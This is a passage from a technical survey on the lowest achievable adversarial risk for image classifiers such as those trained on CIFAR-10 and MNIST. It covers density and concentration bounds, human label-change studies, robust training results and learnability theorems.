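The main reason is probably the density estimate. Nobody knows the true density of each CIFAR-10 class, so Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability on every sample image and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, determines how far the estimated classes extend beyond the images. Zhang and Sun don't report the bandwidth they used for CIFAR-10.

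With very narrow bumps, the paper's formula would give no error, and the calculated limit would be 100 percent. This is because the closest training images from different classes are 54/255 apart, and spreading both twice by 2/255 closes only 8/255 of that distance. All of the 32.5 percent error therefore comes from the bumps filling the space between the images.

In one or two dimensions, a large sample shows how wide the bumps should be, because each point has many close neighbours. In 3,072 dimensions, even the nearest images are far apart, so they give little guidance about the right width. Narrow bumps leave every image isolated and make the classes look perfectly separated, while wide bumps merge the classes. The calculation therefore replaces the unsupported assumption that nothing lies between the sample images with another unsupported assumption about what lies there.

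In a second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) apply the same approach to a weaker requirement, under which a classifier must be right about the input itself but may fail on a small share κ of the random perturbations around it. They prove that the highest possible accuracy rises with κ, and that every input where the best classifier meets this requirement is fully robust within some smaller distance. The weaker requirement may be enough when perturbations come from camera noise, but an adversary would look for the rare perturbations on which the classifier fails.

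### Gaussian clouds around the images

Pydi and Jog also filled the space between the images, but they stated how: with the Gaussian clouds that gave a floor of at least 0.25 for cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They kept the pairing from the sample floor and moved probability only between the two clouds of each pair. If the images in pair i are dᵢ apart and there are n pairs, this gives

R*_ε ≥ (1/n) Σ Q((dᵢ/2 − ε)/σ),

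where any pair with dᵢ/2 ≤ ε contributes one half. This is only a lower bound, because a cleverer coupling could also move probability between clouds from different pairs.

The pairing is largely arbitrary. Every sampled cat is more than 6 away from every sampled dog, so at this budget all pairings have the same cost in the assignment problem. Pairing more similar cats and dogs would give a higher bound for the clouds.

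The reported value of 0.25 requires a σ of about 9.2, which is half the mean distance between images of the two classes, so that distance must be about 18.4. Only colour values on a scale from 0 to 1 fit these figures. On that scale, a distance of 18.4 over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square difference of 0.33 per value, a third of the full range, which is plausible for two unrelated photographs. On a scale from 0 to 255, σ would be about 2,350, and the formula would give 0.16 with or without an adversary whose budget is 3. If the values had been rescaled to have a variance of 1, the formula would give about 0.18.

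The bound quickly falls toward zero as the noise decreases. At a budget of 3, it reaches 1 percent only when σ is about 2.7, and noise of that size would still overwhelm any photograph.

Pydi and Jog chose these clouds because people often add Gaussian noise to training images to make classifiers more robust. They conclude that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 0.25 on CIFAR-10 at this budget, even when trained with such noise. This doesn't follow from the calculation, which assumes that the test images are noisy too.

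Suppose the only possible inputs are −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and we train a classifier on copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. With enough copies, it will learn to put the cut-off at 0. On noisy inputs with a budget of 0.5, its adversarial risk is Q(0.5), or 31 percent, and no classifier can do better. On the original inputs, it makes no errors for any budget below 1. Noise in the training data affects which classifier we get, but not the distribution we test it on. The bound of 0.25 would apply to a system that received images of cats and dogs only through an extremely noisy camera.

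### Small errors in high-dimensional spaces

The last argument uses concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost all of the rest. If a classifier errs on such a set, the adversary can turn most inputs into errors by moving them slightly.

Pydi and Jog list several versions of this argument. Gilmer and colleagues proved one for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and Mahloujifar and colleagues and Dohmatob proved others for broader families of distributions. Shafahi and colleagues used the same idea in their inevitability theorem for classes spread through a cube.

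For a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, the exact result is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If a classifier errs on a share α of the cloud, then the share within an ℓ2 distance of ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

The share is smallest when a flat boundary separates the errors from the rest. Any other shape exposes at least as many points.

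| Initial error α | Within 1σ of an error | Within 2σ | Within 3σ | Within 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9% | 37% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 percent | 1.8% | 14% | 46% | 97% |
| One in a million | 0.009% | 0.3% | 4% | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how small these distances are relative to the cloud. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points are typically 78σ apart. An adversary who can move inputs by 5σ, about 6 percent of that distance, can raise the error rate from 1 percent to more than 99 percent.

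The two Gaussian classes with centres 3 from the origin follow this pattern exactly. Without an adversary, the best classifier errs on Q(3), or about 0.1 percent, of each class. By the inequality, at least a share Q(3 − ε) of points lies within ε of an error, and this bound is the actual minimum in this example.

The argument requires a nonzero initial error, as the last row of the table shows. If the initial error is zero, there are no errors for other inputs to be near, and the inequality gives no lower bound on adversarial risk. Concentration can turn a small overlap between classes into a large lower bound, but it can't show that the classes overlap. All of these theorems are therefore consistent with the true supports being far apart.

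They do lead to a positive floor without any initial error if the classes together fill a single cloud. Suppose that all cats and dogs form one Gaussian cloud, that each picture has a definite label, and that half of them are cats. A classifier that always gives the correct label has no initial error, but the adversary can still move cats into the dogs' region and dogs into the cats' region. By applying the inequality to the sets S in Strassen's theorem, we can show that the floor is at least

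Φ(2ε/σ) − ½,

however the labels divide the cloud. At a budget of 0.1σ, this is about 8 percent. In this case, there is no gap between the classes, so they touch along the whole boundary. With a wide gap between the cats and the dogs, they wouldn't form a single Gaussian cloud, and this bound wouldn't apply.

### Are real images concentrated in this way?

The theorems describe idealised distributions, and photographs may be distributed very differently. We can test this by looking for a set that contains a given share of all images but has few other images nearby. Every such set puts an upper limit on the adversarial risk that concentration alone makes unavoidable.

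A simple candidate is the brightest 5 percent of images. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly these images, and the average brightness of photographs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 can change the average brightness by at most 0.009, so no more than 6 percent of all images are within reach of an error. With an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255, about 9 percent are. If images were instead spread evenly through the 3,072-dimensional cube, any classifier with a 5 percent error rate would have at least 35 percent of images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of an error.

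The difference arises because the colour values in a photograph rise and fall together. When images are drawn uniformly from a cube, each value varies independently, so average brightness is nearly the same for all images. An adversary can then move an image a long way through the distribution by changing its average brightness slightly. The same change has less effect on photographs because their average brightness varies much more.

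Mahloujifar and colleagues searched image datasets for such sets in 2019, and Prescott and colleagues improved on their method in 2021. Both found much weaker limits on robustness than the theorems for idealised spaces would suggest. They searched only sets with simple shapes, because an unrestricted search could pick 5 percent of the sampled images one by one. The sampled images are all far apart, so none of the others would be within reach of those picked, and concentration would seem to have no effect, just as the sample floor is zero when any classifier is allowed.

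These measurements show that concentration doesn't prevent a classifier with some errors from being robust on most images. They don't show that a good classifier's errors could form the kind of set the search found. The search ignores labels, and there is no reason why a classifier should misclassify exactly the brightest images.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* addresses this with the human judgments in CIFAR-10H. The study trained several kinds of networks on CIFAR-10 and examined their test errors at different stages of training. As the networks became more accurate, their remaining errors increasingly fell on images whose labels people also found uncertain. The study therefore accounted for label uncertainty when estimating the highest robustness possible for any classifier with a given initial error. Considering only sets of errors with enough uncertain images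 leaves fewer sets to choose from, so the smallest share of images within the adversary's reach can only stay the same or rise. This makes the estimates more realistic, but they still assume an error rate, so they can't establish whether the lowest possible risk is zero.

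## Whether the original label is still right after a large perturbation

An adversary with a large enough budget can alter a photograph of a cat until everyone who sees it calls it a dog. The adversarial risk of zero for CIFAR-10 depends on a definition that still treats "cat" as the correct label, so a classifier that labels the altered image "dog" is counted as wrong. At large budgets, a classifier may therefore have to assign different labels than people would to reach an adversarial risk of zero.

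### Two definitions of an adversarial error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions of adversarial error by the answer they expect for the altered input x′. Let c be the true labelling function, which gives every input its correct label. The standard definition expects c(x), the label of the original input, so an error means f(x′) ≠ c(x). The alternative expects c(x′), the correct label of the altered input itself, which changes the risk to

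R′_ε(f) = Pr[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

If a large perturbation makes an image of a cat look like a dog, the standard definition of adversarial risk still treats "cat" as the correct label and counts "dog" as an error. The alternative definition uses the label that fits the altered image, so it accepts "dog" and counts "cat" as an error.

The true labelling function has zero risk under the alternative at every budget, but its standard risk can be large. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which the inputs are strings of bits and the label depends on whether certain bits have an odd sum. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so the true labelling function has a standard risk of 100 percent at a budget of one bit.

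Both papers prefer the alternative for this reason, but computing it requires knowing the correct label of every image the adversary could produce, whereas the standard definition needs only the labels already in the dataset.

If no allowed perturbation changes the correct label of a possible input, the true labelling function has no adversarial risk under either definition, so the true floor is zero. So if every possible input has one definite label, the true floor can be positive only at budgets where some inputs change or lose their correct label. The converse doesn't hold, and the floor can be low even at a budget large enough to change most labels.

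### The budget that turns every image grey

The floor for MNIST jumps to one half at an ℓ∞ budget of ½, where the adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier can give the grey image only one label, so with two equally likely classes it errs on all of one of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer does no worse, so

R*_½ = ½.

The transport theorem gives the same result, because no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so D_ε is zero at a budget of ½. The argument depends only on the range of pixel values, so it holds for samples and for true distributions, and for cats and dogs as well as for two random halves of one class. With ten equally likely classes, the lowest possible adversarial risk at this budget is 90 percent.

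The lowest possible adversarial risk must therefore stop being zero at or before an ℓ∞ budget of ½, whatever the dataset. In ℓ2, the adversary can turn every CIFAR-10 image grey with a budget of √3,072/2, or about 27.7. Pydi and Jog's ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 is 31 percent of the budget needed to turn every image grey, and their ℓ2 budget of 3 is only 11 percent of it.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that when the adversary can reach every input, the best classifier is a constant under the standard definition but is still the true labelling function under the alternative definition.

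An adversary can make low-contrast pictures indistinguishable with a budget well below ½. If all the colour values of a cat photograph and a dog photograph lie in the same band of width w, the two are at most w apart, so a budget of w/2 is enough to turn both into the same image. At 40/255 the band can be 80 steps wide, almost a third of the full range. Dim or foggy photographs could fit in such a band, so a positive true floor at 40/255 is plausible. But if the sample floor is exactly zero at that budget, no band of this width contains both a sampled cat and a sampled dog. For any given band, at least one class then has no picture in it among its 5,000 images, so with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.06 percent of that class fall in the band.

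Whether a budget is large enough to raise the optimal adversarial risk depends on the distance between the classes. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 lets the adversary change every pixel by 76 steps out of 255, but it is less than half the smallest distance between training digits of different classes (0.737). On the German traffic signs, a budget of 10/255 is already large enough to raise the optimal risk.

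### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether people give MNIST digits a new label after perturbations that robust classifiers ignore. For each norm, their program altered 100 random test digits. It slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, chose the one closest to the original, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget.

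Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70 percent of people chose the same new one. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same answer.

| Perturbation | Digits with a changed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, program | 37% |
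| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| Typically about 25 of the 784 pixels, by any amount | 55% |

These percentages are lower limits on the share of digits whose label can change, because the search program was simple and a better one might succeed more often.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to give at least 87 percent of the MNIST test digits their original label under every perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered at that budget, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it uses the standard definition. On the digits whose labels had changed, networks trained for robustness also agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused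 by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this pattern for MNIST.

These label changes imply little about the lowest achievable adversarial risk. The same network has an adversarial risk of at most 13 percent on the test digits at a budget of 0.4. If its training did not use those digits, the lowest achievable risk on the true MNIST distribution at that budget is at most about 14 percent, even though a person with an image editor can change the label of 88 percent of the digits.

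### Why the dataset contains no such digits

No MNIST test digit is within 0.812 of a training digit with a different label. Suppose changing a test digit by at most 0.4 makes people see a different digit. The changed image is still at least 0.41 from every training image of the digit they now see. So people can read an image as a 5 even when it is far from every 5 in the training set.

This is possible because the MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Images of two different digits nearly always differ by most of the full range at some pixel, but people can also read a faint grey stroke that changes its pixels by only 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset prepared this way might not contain their altered digits. The adversary can still produce them, but they don't affect the floor, which depends only on distances between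 images that occur in the distribution.

Tramèr and colleagues also construct a distribution with this property. The correct label is the sign of one number, which is +½ in one class and −½ in the other, so a change greater than ½ can reverse it. A second number is almost unrelated to the label in the true distribution, but in the cleaned-up dataset it is nearly always +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. If it matches the class 99 percent of the time, a classifier that uses only this number is right about 99 percent of the time under perturbations of up to 0.99. The optimal adversarial risk on the cleaned-up dataset is therefore only about 1 percent, even for perturbations nearly twice as large as those needed to reverse the correct label.

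A broader distribution would have a higher floor on adversarial risk. When Tramèr and colleagues let the adversary rotate and shift the digits slightly before perturbing them, robustness at large budgets became harder to achieve, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. So the floor at a budget of 0.4 depends on whether "the true distribution" means digits prepared like those in MNIST or handwritten digits in general.

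If a perturbation of size ε can turn a cat image that could occur naturally into a dog image that could also occur naturally, the optimal adversarial risk is positive at every budget above ε/2.

### CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that the network misclassified, and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

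On average, the people got about 64 percent of the altered images right. Assuming that they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46 percent over the whole test set. The attack did not cause all of the remaining errors. Accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 25 percentage points higher, so people still got more than a tenth of those wrong. Such errors account for 3 or 4 of the nearly 10 percentage points of human error.

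The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four participants, or one confident participant, gave the original label. By this standard, 727 images (7.3 percent of the test set) were invalid. For 39 percent of these, or about 280 images (2.8 percent of the test set), most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. In one example, participants no longer saw the horse in a picture labelled "horse". The other invalid images showed no clear object.

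Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. They take the agreement with the human result as evidence that perfect robustness is impossible at this budget. But neither figure is a limit for all classifiers. The MNIST network kept the original label on many digits where people changed theirs, and a classifier for photographs could in principle do the same.

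The estimate for people could be too high or too low. It comes from only three people, all from the research team, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so one aimed at human vision might have lowered their accuracy further. The network's result is more useful for bounding the floor. If the attacks found nearly all of the network's errors, the true floor at 8/255 is at most about 27 percent, below the one third implied by the best network of March 2021.

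We would need to know whether the altered images could occur as ordinary photographs to get a lower bound on the optimal risk. By the same reasoning as for MNIST, each of the 280 or so images is at least 48/255 away from every training image of the class that people now see in it. If such images occur with their new labels, the optimal risk on the true distribution is positive at every budget above 4/255. But for that risk to be as high as 3 percent, the altered images would have to be about as common as the originals, and nothing in the study suggests that they are.

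Two studies from 2025 add little on this point. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255, along with a short list of classes. Like the attacked model, most people saw a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two selected images can show that such changes are possible, but not how often they happen. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered by up to 8/255. They weren't asked which class they saw, and a person can notice a perturbation and still recognise the original class.

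### Larger changes to photographs

Label changes are easier to find at higher budgets. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judge by eye that attacks on CIFAR-10 images are imperceptible at 8/255, though Bartoldson and colleagues' results contradict this for a minority of images. Addepalli and colleagues also show a frog that looks partly like a deer at 16/255, and they find that many images change class at 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people. Pydi and Jog's budget of 40/255 is larger than all of these. A classifier with zero adversarial risk at that budget would have to keep the original label for many images that people see as something else.

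The type of perturbation matters as much as its size. Addepalli and colleagues found that some attacks at 16/255 leave the class unchanged, especially those that search at random instead of following a robust network's gradients. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They prove that constructing a distance under which images with the same label are always closer than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because the nearest-neighbour rule with that distance would classify perfectly. No budget in a simple norm can therefore include every change that preserves the label and exclude every change that alters it.

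*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports the largest effects on people. The researchers used robust networks to alter ImageNet photographs, and 119 people sorted the altered images into nine categories after seeing each for 0.2 seconds. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

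Two ImageNet photographs at this resolution are typically about 130 apart, so an adversary would need a budget of about 65 to turn both into the same image. People changed their answers at less than half that budget. Moving a photograph towards a random picture from the target category took a budget of 47 before more than 10 percent of people chose the target, compared with 9 for perturbations generated with the best robust network. Evidently, a small perturbation can move a photograph from one category to another without bringing it near other photographs in the dataset.

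These results weaken Pal and colleagues' argument from human vision. People can serve as proof that a robust classifier exists only at budgets where no perturbation changes their answers. At an ℓ2 budget of 30 on ImageNet, human adversarial risk under the standard definition is around 90 percent or higher, so people are not an example of a robust classifier there. The optimal risk may still be low, since another classifier could keep the original labels.

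Robust networks and people also disagree about images that don't start from a photograph. The most recent human study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of up to 4/255. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently classified differently. Sixty people chose between the two suggested classes. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time, but each classifier did no better than chance on the pictures designed to divide it from another. The experiment shows that a classifier trained for low risk under the standard definition can still disagree with people about images outside the dataset. It can't show at which budget the floor becomes positive,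 because the generated pictures weren't within a fixed distance of any photograph.

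## What a zero minimum implies about trained classifiers

The lowest possible adversarial risk on the CIFAR-10 sample is zero for perturbations of up to 8/255, but the most robust trained networks still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attacks of that size. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to current training methods. Others reply that a robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from 50,000 images, or be too complex for any network we could build.

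### Trained networks and the sample floor

Bhagoji and colleagues made the first comparison in 2019, when they trained networks to tell class 3 from class 7 in each of their three datasets. They used adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. An attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's loss L, a penalty for wrong answers. The training step then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. In symbols, the aim is

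min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ).

On unaltered images, the networks were 99.9 percent accurate for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97 percent for CIFAR-10. Under ℓ2 attacks, their error exceeded the minimum possible on the sample, and the gap grew with the attack budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Pydi and Jog still found a minimum error of zero for cats and dogs at twice the CIFAR-10 limit.

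Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at such budgets the attack moves a large share of the images close to the network's decision boundary. They measured the floor and the networks' errors on the same training images, so the difference between the two can't come from a failure to generalise to new images. Either training failed to find a better network or the architecture couldn't represent one. The attack may also have missed some errors, in which case the true difference is larger.

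### The best robust accuracy so far

The ordinary network in the RobustBench ranking classifies 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none under attack at 8/255. The earliest adversarially trained network in the ranking, from 2018, reaches 44.04 percent under attack. In April 2026, the top entry was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024, which reaches 73.71 percent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first.

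The highest published figure appears to be 74.97 percent, which is not in the ranking. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a network that also classifies 95.76 percent of unaltered images correctly. The network was tested with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. Stronger attacks reduced the figure for one RobustBench entry with an unusual added component from 75.28 to 73.10 percent, but they have lowered the figures for conventional networks in the ranking by little more than 0.1 points, so 74.97 percent is probably about right.

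If the attacks found nearly all of this network's errors, the lowest achievable error at 8/255 is at most about 26 percent. This upper bound is much lower at smaller budgets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a network with 91.74 percent robust accuracy at 2/255, far above the 67.49 percent that Zhang and Sun calculated as the maximum for any classifier.

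### Smoothness and new images

Yang and colleagues examined two possible causes of the remaining error. Their existence proof uses scores that change slowly around the data, so they measured how quickly trained networks' scores change. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the perturbation that changed the scores most per unit of distance, then averaged these ratios over the images. They also compared robust accuracy on training and test images. The CIFAR-10 figures below are for a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and a fairly weak attack.

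| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |

Gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss at the training images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues based TRADES on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It penalises changes in the network's output within the budget, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

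The most robust networks are also the smoothest, but smoothness doesn't guarantee robustness. Gradient regularisation produces a network nearly as smooth as an adversarially trained one, but with half the robust accuracy. The rate at which a network's scores change with its input is also hard to interpret on its own, because halving all the scores would halve the rate without changing any predictions.

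The difference between training and test images is more informative. The adversarially trained network classifies 93.5 percent of its training images correctly under attack, so its adversarial risk on the sample is fairly close to the minimum of zero, but its accuracy under attack is 50 points lower on new images. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the corresponding drop for the robust methods is at most about 3 points.

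Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a standard way to improve performance on new data. It switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each training step, half of them for SVHN and a fifth for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and method | Training images, without → with dropout | Test images, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 79.9% → 64.4% | 54.2% → 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 6) | 82.0% → 69.2% | 58.1% → 63.2% |
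| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 93.5% → 87.1% | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | 91.2% → 78.8% | 48.6% → 52.3% |

On SVHN, dropout raised robust test accuracy by about 4 to 8 points for every robust method tested. On CIFAR-10, it helped only TRADES. Yang and colleagues emphasise that dropout narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, and they conclude that robust training needs better tools for generalisation. But most of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy on the training images. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16 points because robust accuracy fell by 12 points on training images and rose by 4 on test images.

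### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

Yang and colleagues' proof shows that a robust classifier exists if the true classes are separated. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that learning one can still be impossible. For any number n of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- Every problem in the family has a classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy.
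- One simple learning rule achieves 100 percent ordinary accuracy on every problem.
- Every learning algorithm that receives n examples has an average robust accuracy below 51 percent over the family.

Each input in these problems has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they form a corner of a (d − 1)-dimensional cube. A rule φ assigns the label +1 or −1 to each corner, and the family contains one problem for every possible rule. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny constant δ.

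Without an adversary, a classifier can read the label from the sign of the last number. An adversary with a budget of δ can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to rely on the corner. Given φ, it can round the first d − 1 numbers to the nearest corner and look up the label, which works for any budget below 1.

A learner knows φ only for the corners in its sample. There are 2^(d−1) corners, at least 64 times as many as examples. At a corner that is not in the sample, both labels are equally likely over the whole family, so any guess is right half the time. The average error is therefore at least

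½ (1 − n/2^(d−1)) ≥ ½ (1 − 1/64) ≈ 49.2 percent.

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is only 23. The cube then has 4.2 million relevant corners, and the sample covers at most 1.2 percent of them.

Two inputs with different labels are always more than 2 apart, so the optimal adversarial risk is zero for any budget below 1, both on the sample and on the true distribution. Even if we could prove that the optimal risk on the true distribution of cats and dogs is zero, that wouldn't show that anyone could find a robust classifier from the available photographs.

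But the theorem averages over all possible rules, almost all of which have no pattern. Photographs do have patterns, so learning from them may be far easier. Prach and Lampert therefore tested whether CIFAR-10 has anything like the tiny but informative last number. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them.

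Leaving out the first 512 of the 3,072 components removes about 98 percent of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on the rest still classified about 85 percent of test images correctly. The 16 strongest components contain 72 percent of the variance, but a network trained on them alone classified only 43 percent of test images correctly. When the researchers combined these 16 with the weak components and left out those in between, ordinary accuracy was 86 percent and robust accuracy was 35 percent.

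CIFAR-10 therefore contains weak signals that help ordinary classifiers and are small enough for an adversary to erase. It only partly resembles the cube, since real images also have intermediate components that robust networks can use.

### How many examples and how large a network

Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough. If some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ budget of δ and all input values lie between 0 and 1, then with 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples the nearest-neighbour classifier has an average robust accuracy of at least 99 percent at half that budget. With that many examples, nearly every new input has a training example of its own class within δ, while the other classes are at least 2δ away. For robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this guarantee requires about 10^3,700 images.

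Prach and Lampert discuss a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues in which robustness requires a much smaller increase in training examples. The classes in that result are Gaussian clouds, and one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples.

Suppose the average of one class is +1 or −1 in each coordinate, and the other class has the opposite average. A learner estimates the average from n examples with noise of standard deviation σ, and uses the estimate to weight the coordinates. The estimate is off by about σ/√n in each coordinate. Without an adversary, these errors largely cancel out over many coordinates. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every coordinate in the most harmful direction, so their effects add up to about 0.8·ε·d·σ/√n. The true signal is about d, so it exceeds this only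 if n is larger than roughly 0.6·ε²σ². In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, σ² grows like √d, which gives their bound apart from the logarithm. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is only about 55.

Later work made this result more precise and found much harder problems. Bhagoji and colleagues removed the remaining factor of log d between the upper and lower bounds by deriving an exact formula for the lowest risk any learning rule can reach. According to Prach and Lampert, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that when a perfect robust classifier exists, learning one with the largest possible margin can take d times as many examples. Prach and Lampert's own theorem makes the penalty exponential, even for budgets much smaller than that margin.

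Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

A robust classifier may also need an extremely large network. In 2022, Li and colleagues proved that for some well-separated classes the required size grows exponentially with the dimension. We can see how this happens in the cube problems, which have 2^(2^(d−1)) possible rules. A network with P parameters of 32 bits each can take at most 2^(32P) forms, so most rules require about 2^(d−1)/32 parameters or more. That is about 131,000 parameters when d is 23, but no computer could hold the network if d were 3,072. An ordinary classifier needs only the last number in the input, whatever the dimension.

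Fitting a sample is much easier. Prach and Lampert trained a network to near-perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at an ℓ2 budget of 1, seven times the budget in their other experiments, but it did much worse on test images. They conclude that network size isn't the current bottleneck, though they note that networks large enough to fit 50,000 images may still be too small for the whole distribution.

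### Fitting wrong labels

Networks can also become vulnerable by fitting mistakes in their training labels. Suppose 5,000 night pictures are spread evenly over brightness from 0 to 0.4, and 1 percent of them are wrongly labelled "day". A classifier that fits every training label must output "day" at those 50 brightness values. If it makes these errors only at those exact values, its ordinary error on new pictures can still be zero. But an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can move about 92 percent of new night pictures to one of the 50 values. A cut-off at 0.5 does not fit the wrong labels and makes no errors at this budget.

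Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a general version for two classes. Let C be a bounded region that contains a share p of the probability, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N / (pη)) · log(2N/τ),

then with probability at least 1 − τ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least p/4 at budget ε, judged by the correct labels.

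The proof uses a set of balls that together contain much of the region's probability, each holding a substantial share. With enough examples, each ball contains a wrongly labelled example. Any point in the ball is at most ε away from that example, so the adversary can move the point onto it.

A classifier with zero adversarial risk on a sample fits every recorded label, including the wrong ones, so the theorem applies to it. With enough data, such a classifier can be far from robust on new inputs. The best classifier for the true distribution doesn't have to fit the wrong labels.

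For images, "enough data" is again far more than anyone could collect. At a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need at least 10^784 examples, although earlier experiments found that label noise had a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement can't be reduced much in general. For points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, when d is large, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and still have almost no adversarial risk, because the examples are so far apart that few new points lie near a mistake. For d = 3,072, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

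So the theorem doesn't explain why wrong labels harm real networks trained on so few examples. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the harm depends on which of the many possible classifiers training tends to produce. They also found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones. They cite experiments in which adversarial training did not memorise wrong labels, so wrong labels may harm robustly trained networks less than ordinary ones.

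### Dividing the remaining error

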